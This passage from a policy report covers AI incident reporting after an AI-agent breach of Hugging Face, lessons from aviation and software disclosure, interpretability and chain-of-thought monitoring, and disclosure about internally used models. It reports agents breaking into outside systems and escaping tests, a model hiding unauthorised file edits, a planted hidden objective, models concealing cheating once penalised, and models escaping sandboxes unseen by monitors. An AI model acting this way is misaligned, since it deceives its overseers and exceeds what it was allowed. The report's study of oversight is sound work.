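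The August findings make the case for treating the breach as reportable stronger than the state's answer suggests, though still open to dispute. They also expose a flaw in the definition. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before the evidence of concealment came out. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that a report is supposed to uncover.

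Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One reason is that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. An unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part. A future breach might involve only unreleased models.

The AI Office has treated the matter as within its powers. It sent its requests after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another event, "RubyGems", and the Act does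 not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be to require one. Outsiders cannot work out a consistent threshold from these decisions.

### What other developers disclosed

The Hugging Face case prompted other companies to look for, or at least talk about, similar events. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Merken and Scarcella. Meta also disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test described earlier, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, which shows that incidents can begin with an outside tester. SB 53 covers any critical incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, so the developer would have to report one even if someone else was running the test.

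METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The July breach was therefore part of a pattern, but the count does not measure how common such events are at any one company. A developer with no known incidents may have safer models, have weaker monitoring or be more willing to keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds, but these did not prevent the confusion in July.

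### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it began supporting only after the governor signed it. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI defined these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

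The proposal would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. It would probably not cover the German wiki, which anyone could edit and which held no secrets, or an escape that a company stopped before it reached an outsider. The word "could" leaves some room for near misses, but the proposal is weakest on the kind of event that OpenAI had not disclosed.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session. In late October, California lawmakers questioned AI executives in committee and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the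 governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

Several federal bills would also help, but none had become law by early December 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier, includes a duty to report critical incidents.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, names the breach as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models.
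- Another bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella quote its sponsor's description of it as a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".
- A Senate proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. It is about a duty of care more than about incidents.

The third is closest to a duty to report near misses. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

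### What aviation got right

The California expert report of 2025 raised the idea of a public registry of AI incidents, similar to systems in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. American aviation learned the value of reporting near misses from a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

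The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send it roughly 100,000 reports a year. Three features explain much of its success. Reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports to penalise people, except in cases involving crimes or accidents, and someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA sends out alerts and publishes what it learns, so people who report can see that their reports make a difference.

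A different system covers accidents and the most serious incidents. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates independently and publishes its findings. The law bars using the Board's final reports in lawsuits for damages.

AI has no equivalent of NASA's role. California's reports go to a state office that can pass them to other agencies, and SB 53 gives a developer no protection for admitting a mistake. The aviation system also lets individuals report directly, without their employer's approval. Some OpenAI employees who knew about the wiki ended up talking to journalists. A trusted, confidential channel might have brought the facts to an expert sooner, with less risk of revealing something dangerous.

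Copying the aviation system would not be enough, however. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so NASA can remove the names from a report and keep the lesson. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a description of the model or the test would often identify the company. A lesson about one aircraft can also stay useful for decades, while a developer may replace its model within months. Reports on AI would therefore have to focus on causes that carry over to later models, such as failed monitoring or a task that encouraged cheating.

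### What software disclosure got right

The software industry's 90-day convention, mentioned earlier, is part of a practice called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately first, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to fix it quickly. Each flaw also gets a number in a shared catalogue, so thousands of companies can check whether they have fixed it.

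The system worked in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI told the company, which released a fix. According to Willison, the company's release notes list eight catalogued flaws credited to OpenAI. Other users of the software could protect themselves without waiting for anyone to decide whether the breach was legally reportable.

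There is no similar process for the models' behaviour. When a developer finds that its own model deceives people, no outsider has set a deadline for disclosing it, because the developer found the problem itself. Von Arx and Byrd could put that kind of pressure on OpenAI only because the agents had left traces on a public website, whereas most misbehaviour inside a company leaves no public traces.

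A dangerous tendency in a model is harder to repair than a software flaw. OpenAI could improve its monitoring and isolate its tests within weeks, but it could not send the industry a patch that stops models from cheating on hard tasks. Other developers can still use a warning to check their own models and test environments. They would need a shared vocabulary to recognise when two companies had seen the same problem.

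### Hazards of reporting, and how to reduce them

An attacker can learn from an incident report how to repeat the incident. Forlini notes that Hugging Face published specific lines of code, while OpenAI's report contained almost none of that detail. Most readers lost little by this. OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the models, which was a more serious omission because outsiders need to know whether the task had pushed the models towards extreme behaviour. The questions Arnold and Llerena would want answered include this one, how hard the test environment was to escape, how long detection took and whether similar events had happened before. A developer can answer nearly all of them without describing how the attack worked, and can handle the technical details through coordinated disclosure.

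Legal exposure is a harder problem. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI after the company disclosed the breach, which may make its rivals less willing to disclose their own. One remedy is to bar regulators and plaintiffs from using a prompt, honest report of a near miss as evidence against the company that filed it. The protection should cover only the report, so that investigators could still use the company's own records to prove negligence. It should not apply to harm to outsiders, who may have a right to compensation. Without these limits, a company could avoid the consequences of reckless testing by reporting it.

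A duty to report incidents, like a duty to report test results, can tempt a developer not to look for problems, because SB 53's reporting deadline runs only from when the developer discovers an incident. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI has proposed a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation, which would reduce the advantage of not looking, especially if the law set a minimum standard for the monitoring. Reports from the public and from employees would help catch what a developer misses or hides.

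A broad reporting duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. If a model crosses its limits in 3.1% of 1,000 test scenarios, a regulator would learn less from 31 separate forms than from one line in a system card. Incidents are also difficult to count. METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents shared a message board and a purpose, so one report on the common cause would be far more useful than 700 reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages risk.

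Arnold and Llerena suggest quick reports for a small number of severe events and periodic ones for most of the rest. If a report would interfere with stopping an attack, a brief notice could come first and the details later. Combined with the lessons of aviation and software, this suggests different rules for different kinds of event:

| Event | Report to officials | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
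| Serious incident, such as a breach of an outside company or the theft of weights | Brief notice within 72 hours, then a full account of the causes | A prompt summary, with technical details after fixes are in place |
| Near miss, such as an escape that harms nobody | Within 15 days, with limits on its use as evidence | The cause and the lesson, without the company's name where possible |
| Dangerous behaviour that stays inside a test | Totals every few months, with any surprising case described | Results in the system card |

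Under these rules, the July breach would have required a notice within days, whether or not it met a legal definition of deception. The unauthorised internet access in May and the German wiki would have counted as near misses. A developer would still have to classify each event, and would be tempted to choose the less serious category. Officials could check some of these decisions by examining a random sample of the developer's internal incident records each year.

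## Interpretability: whether the developer itself can see inside

After an incident, a developer can report what its model did and still not know why. Unlike the other forms of transparency, which require a company to disclose what it knows, interpretability requires it to find out more. Until it does, even an honest company may have little to publish about why its model acted as it did.

Developers do not fully understand how their models work internally because of how they make them. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each instruction. Training a model instead produces weights that work well together, with no description of what they do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant, because the developer sets the conditions and the internal mechanisms form by themselves.

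### Three things people call a transparent model

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found that it used two paths at once, one that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, but the model had not used it.

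People may call a model transparent if they can follow its internal computations, if its written reasoning (the chain of thought) reflects how it reached an answer, or if it gives users a clear explanation. The explanation is the weakest evidence for safety because a deceptive model could also give a good one. The chain of thought is more useful because the model writes it before answering and often needs it to work out the answer.

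A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a person can follow the text), coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed) and faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning). Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

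### How researchers find features and trace circuits

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers first hoped that each number, or neuron, would stand for one concept. In language models, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, because a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many of them. To separate the concepts, researchers commonly proceed in four steps:

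1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild those activations from a long list of patterns, using only a few patterns at a time.
3. They look at which texts make each pattern active. A pattern that matches a recognisable concept is called a feature. There are millions of them, so another AI model does most of the labelling.
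4. They strengthen or weaken a feature and watch whether the model's behaviour changes.

The last step matters because a feature might be active during a behaviour without causing it. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit is a set of features that affect one another. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to activate one for Austin. A researcher who traces this can tell that the model reached the answer in two steps rather than recalling a sentence about Dallas.

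### How much of a model these methods explain

Nobody can say what percentage of a model its developer can see inside, but the partial measures are low. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of the model's concepts at most.

Researchers can also replace a model's activations with a version rebuilt from features and measure how well the model still works. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, so the features missed much of what the model relies on.

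Circuits are harder to find. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed hours to understand the result even for prompts of a few dozen words, and an AI agent may write tens of thousands of words in one task. The tracing results come from older models, and the methods have improved since, but the models have also become larger and more complicated.

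### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether partial knowledge is enough by planting a problem in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. They gave the model documents about 52 invented flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

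Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong, without knowing how the model had been trained. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data and tried to provoke suspicious behaviour. In some cases, as Amodei mentions, they also made productive use of interpretability tools.

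The experiment suggests that an auditor needs the weights and the training data, neither of which a system card or a public data summary provides. But four teams are a tiny sample, and the fourth may have been unlucky or less skilled. The test was also easier in one respect than a real audit, because the training documents openly described the reward models' flaws and a team could find the objective by searching the text. The experiment does not show that auditors could find a bad aim that a model developed by accident. There might be no document describing it, so they would have to rely more on the model's behaviour and internals.

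### Interpretability in system cards

The most impressive published use of these methods on a frontier model is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found features it labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others. *Section 4b* of the same notes describes how an automated system regularly sampled training transcripts and looked for features linked to deception, cheating and distress, so that people could examine the flagged cases without reading every transcript.

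In one case, an early version of the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then hid the edits from the record of changes. *Agentic AI*, a newsletter by kenhuangus, quotes the card's finding that features for concealment and manipulation were active even when the model's written reasoning showed no explicit sign of them. Someone who read only the reasoning could have missed the intent. However, the model's actions had already raised suspicion, which interpretability then confirmed.

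The card also contains results that nobody could have found by reading transcripts. *Overview*, another part of the notes, reports that internal patterns linked to positive emotions made the model more impulsive, while patterns linked to negative emotions made it more cautious. It also reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from one audit.

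Other companies publish less of this kind of evidence. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a review of the GPT-6 Astra system card, says that OpenAI depends on reading the model's chain of thought and does not yet use other techniques for looking inside its models, though it is investing in alternatives. A reader comparing the two companies' cards might mistake Anthropic's examination of its model's internals for a sign that they were more worrying than those of OpenAI's model.

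### Amodei and Nanda on detecting deception

The main argument for interpretability as a safeguard is that a deceptive model can give testers the answers they want, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that has a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on reliable scans within five to ten years of 2025. But he expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the scans might come too late. He therefore wants more researchers to work on the problem, and export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on safety. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

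Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to share this hope. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda objects that people hold tests of behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability. The best tools introduce errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception cannot be sure that they didn't miss it. In comments on the essay, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for only about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they cover.

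Nanda later corrected the essay, because Amodei had not claimed that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. Both want more interpretability research, but they disagree about how far to trust a result that finds no problem. Nanda doubts that, without a breakthrough, interpretability or tests of behaviour can offer something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from superintelligence. He allows that large numbers of AI researchers might produce such a breakthrough.

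In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommended a portfolio of imperfect methods, including probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise one thing in a model's activations. He called probes "really boring" but effective. Wiblin's summary of Nanda's view is that the most ambitious form of interpretability is "probably dead". Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 his team had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and had chosen problems on which it could measure progress.

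The evidence so far supports Nanda's view on reliability. Anthropic found concealment in Mythos Preview by looking for features linked to concealment, and a search for known dangers can miss one that nobody has thought of. Still, the internal evidence from Mythos Preview added something that the written reasoning lacked, even though it cannot prove that a model is safe. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* went further than Nanda and argued that people could probably do better without interpretability, whatever they want to use it for, which now looks too strong.

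### Reading the chain of thought

Developers currently rely much more on a model's written reasoning, because another AI model can read large amounts of it cheaply. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. OpenAI believes it would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running its reasoning monitor on them at the time.

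*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls the chance to monitor a model's chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity". It warns that more reinforcement learning could make the text drift from readable language, and that new designs could let models reason without writing. Developers could also damage the chain of thought by accident. Training a model to give answers that look good can change its reasoning too, because much of the same network produces both.

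Models' reasoning has quickly become harder to monitor. OpenAI had earlier described it as generally easy to monitor, but in September 2026 the company reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning was still legible and informative.

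Outside tests support the same conclusion. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how AI might become harder to oversee. In a December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported results from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. They found that some of the useful properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

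One of these tests measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing out its steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Monitoring works best when a model has to write out its steps, so the more a model can do without writing, the more of its reasoning a monitor can miss.

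The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use, when they haven't been told to.

Monitoring only a model's actions doesn't make up for the loss. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor could see its actions but not its reasoning. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. The institute concludes that monitoring is still useful, but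 sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Some causes of the decline in monitorability are part of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing out their reasoning, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A promise never to train on the chain of thought would therefore slow the decline at best.

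In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. Both can be true, but as monitoring weakens, a developer loses some of its evidence that the model is getting safer.

### How these methods can backfire

A developer can destroy a warning signal by training against it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2025 with a model that cheated on coding tasks and wrote about its plans to cheat. When they penalised it for writing about those plans, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it, so its reasoning looked better but was less useful for monitoring. The same could happen with internal features if a developer rewarded a model for not triggering a deception detector.

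The same problem can develop more slowly when a developer uses the chain of thought to find bad training tasks, fixes them and trains again. Over time, the developer may select a model whose bad behaviour doesn't appear in its reasoning. Developers can hardly ignore what they find, but they can keep some of their monitors out of the training process and use them only as a check.

Interpretability can also speed up AI progress. In 2022, Fu and colleagues designed a more efficient type of language model, partly by testing whether it could copy patterns the way Anthropic's researchers had found that transformers do. Amodei plans to use interpretability for commercial advantage and urges competitors to invest more in it if they want to prevent that. The safety benefit probably outweighs the risk of faster progress, because researchers have many other ways to improve capabilities and few ways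 to look for hidden aims. A company could still publish its findings about a model's safety and withhold the details of how the model does something especially well.

A clearer drawback of publishing raw reasoning is that competitors can train their own models on it. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's models, and the resulting model outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Raw reasoning can also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer.

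When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It also argued that a useful monitor needs to read the model's unaltered thoughts, which the company might not want customers to see. This is a good argument, because a company that publishes all of a model's thoughts has a strong motive to train the model to make them presentable. But it only justifies hiding the reasoning from the public, since an assessor bound to confidentiality could read it without creating the same pressure.

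### What to ask of developers today

No law could sensibly require a developer to explain its model completely. Amodei argues that it isn't clear what a law on scanning models should require companies to do, and would instead require them to disclose how they use interpretability in tests before release. Interpretability is not among the ten subjects that SB 53 requires a safety framework to cover. But companies can already measure how readable and informative a model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five disclosures and examines what three companies already provide.

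| Question | Proposed disclosure | Practice at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need to write out its reasoning? | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Limited access in some cases |
| Can people read it? | Average score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | All report some evidence; Google DeepMind uses this measure |
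| Does it reflect the real reasoning? | Results from several tests, before and after the later stages of training | Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests; none reports the full set |
| Does the monitor catch bad behaviour? | Share of harmful actions that it misses | All report results, from different tests |
| Does reading the reasoning help? | Results with reasoning alone, actions alone, and both | All report comparisons, under different conditions |

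The first disclosure would cover design changes that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, which the European documentation form can miss. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that the model has this design. A company could fairly be asked to tell an assessor about such a change before release and to explain what will replace the monitoring it weakens.

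It would be harder to require developers to keep reasoning readable no matter how much capability they lose. Each company may hesitate to give up some capability for readable reasoning unless its rivals do the same, and Davies and Bearman hope common measurements would give companies that assurance. They also concede that embarrassment may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway. Winter (2026) argues more firmly in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce our ability to scrutinise AI. To make that a workable rule, a regulator could require developers to demonstrate another, equally effective safeguard when a model becomes much harder to monitor.

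Developers should also report when training has affected the chain of thought, even by accident. OpenAI set a useful precedent by disclosing that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. Without the disclosure, outsiders would have kept trusting the models' reasoning, unaware of any reason to doubt it.

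Finally, a developer can disclose what it does not understand about its models. For each serious case of bad behaviour, it could state whether it had found a cause inside the model, inferred one from the model's written reasoning or was guessing. It could list the dangers it searched for in the model's internals, without publishing the detectors. It could also repeat the hidden-objective experiment regularly, planting different problems in copies of its models and reporting how many its auditors missed. Readers could use that number to judge how much to trust the same auditors when they find nothing wrong.

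## Who is told and when: regulators, outside assessors and models not yet released

Most legally required disclosures are due when a company releases a model, and by then its own staff may have used the model for months. Anthropic, for example, wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". It then offered the model only to selected partners.

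### Models that only the company uses

A model can do serious damage before any customer sees it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a misaligned internal model could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into the company's code or poison the training data of its successors. Thieves could also steal an internal model, and an insider could misuse it without anyone outside the company knowing it existed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased prototype.

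Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks release is a poor moment to demand transparency. Companies release models in a hurry, so staff will rush any task that delays a release, and safety researchers will waste time on it. Greenblatt believes that most of the risk probably comes from internal use. If so, a developer that discloses at release does so after much of the danger has begun, and people may wrongly conclude that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company.

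A duty to disclose that starts at release also fails to cover models the company never releases. This matters most if internal models get far ahead of public ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. That could happen if companies become more secretive or if AI speeds up their research. The duty could widen the gap, since a company can avoid it by not releasing its best model.

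Greenblatt would prefer a report every three months or, failing that, one within about a month of each release. The quarterly report would also cover unreleased models that are meaningfully more capable than the public ones, once staff have used them for longer than a set period. A company could wait a few months before revealing such a model, to avoid announcing its next product early.

For now, Greenblatt opposes requiring disclosure before internal use begins, because it would make the rush worse, companies would resist it, and it is hard to say when internal use of a constantly changing model starts. The drawback of a quarterly schedule is that everyone judges today's model partly by evidence about an earlier one. That is acceptable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards could also handle the models it might build in the next six months.

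METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At that rate, three months bring as much improvement as six months did before, so a quarterly report is already less timely than it would have been in 2025.

### What officials learn about internal use

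SB 53 is the first American law to require regular reports on the internal use of AI models. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". New York will require similar confidential summaries from January 2027. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

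The Californian duty is weaker than it sounds, because developers design and carry out the assessments themselves and the law does not list the facts that a summary must contain. The words "any assessment" could also allow a developer that has assessed very little to report very little. The developer's published framework must cover internal use, so sending nothing would be hard to defend, but a few reassuring paragraphs might satisfy the law.

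### Four kinds of information about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions to fill this gap. They focus on models that do "privileged" work, meaning work that shapes the company's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. A model that customers can also use counts if it does this work inside the company.

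| Category | What the developer would disclose | Risk of disclosing it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, where they are much better, their scores on a few tests of AI research skill, and their share of the company's internal computing | Rivals learn about strategy or a coming model, and may speed up their own work; frequent testing is a burden | Tell regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay; give computing figures in summary form or in confidence; test after major updates or every 90 days |
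| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Rivals learn how the company works; high autonomy may attract criticism | Publish a general summary and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards | Which protections exist, how the company has tried to defeat them, and results of tests for misalignment | Attackers or misaligned models learn about weaknesses; poor results are embarrassing | Publish general or redacted accounts and send details through secure channels |
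| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, which behaviour the company watches for, and how it would respond | Outsiders see inadequate procedures; companies may avoid examining themselves, or excuse their practices by pointing to a worse rival | Publish a general summary and have outsiders review the rest in confidence |

The remedy for safeguards distinguishes between how a company trains a model to behave well, which it can usually describe without helping anyone misuse the model, and the exact settings of a monitor, which could show an attacker how to avoid it. The remedies for embarrassment are much weaker. Charnock and colleagues concede that a confidential report protects a company's public reputation but cannot stop a regulator from disliking what it reads. That limit is acceptable, because a regulator who finds dangerous practices ought to object to them.

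If a company could answer only four of the questions, they would want it to disclose the behaviour it watches for and how it plans to respond, the gap in capability between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. That share would be particularly valuable to the public. If it fell from 90% to 20% in a year, readers would know that people were seeing much less of how the company builds its models, while a rival would learn almost nothing it could copy.

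Companies would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. A separate report would be better than a section in a system card, because the card might leave out work unrelated to the model on sale. When little has changed, a company could mostly reaffirm its previous report. Nobody has yet defined a "significant" change, so companies would decide for themselves, but the 90-day limit would stop them from delaying a report indefinitely.

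Outsiders would still find the reports hard to check, because they cannot test a model they cannot use. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their statements form a written record that people can use against them later. This seems too optimistic, since a record deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the truth.

Federal rules may eventually require some of the same disclosures. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the plan appeared while a task force led by Jay Clayton was shaping the federal government's relationship with developers. A month earlier, two Democratic and two Republican senators had proposed a transparency bill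 that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A single federal recipient of disclosures could compare all the companies' practices, which the public cannot do while each company chooses its own measures.

### What each recipient can see, check and do

| Recipient | What they can see | How they can check it | What they can do |
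|---|---|---|---|
| The public | System cards, frameworks and redacted reports | Test released models and compare a company's statements over time | Criticise, buy elsewhere or press for new laws |
| A regulator | Confidential summaries and incident reports; in the EU, further documents on request | The EU can evaluate models; California mostly has to compare documents | Seek penalties; in the EU, also restrict sales |
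| A confidential assessor | Internal models, records and staff, as far as the agreement allows | Run tests and question employees | Publish an opinion and warn the company's board |
| A whistleblower | Whatever the job reveals, including facts the company wanted to hide | Compare official statements with events at work | Warn managers, officials or, with less legal protection, the press |

Few recipients have both detailed knowledge of a developer's risks and the power to act on it. California can sue a developer but receives a short summary of its internal risks. An outside assessor may spend weeks reading internal records and have no authority to stop anything. Disclosure works best when one recipient can pass a warning to another.

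Whistleblowers matter because the company does not decide what they disclose. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish or silence them for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

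The protection has gaps. An engineer in another department who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a dangerous practice may be legal. SB 53 also does not list journalists among the protected recipients, although the public learned from journalists that OpenAI had known about its agents' activity on the German wiki. In the EU, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower protection has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

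Contracts can silence people as effectively as the fear of dismissal. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

### How much access an assessor needs

Outside assessors have usually tested models through the same kind of interface that a customer uses. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. They distinguished four levels of access:

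- **Black-box:** the assessor sends the model questions and reads its answers.
- **Grey-box:** the assessor also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
- **White-box:** the assessor can examine the weights and activations and train the model further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the assessor can read training data, code, internal documents and the company's own test results.

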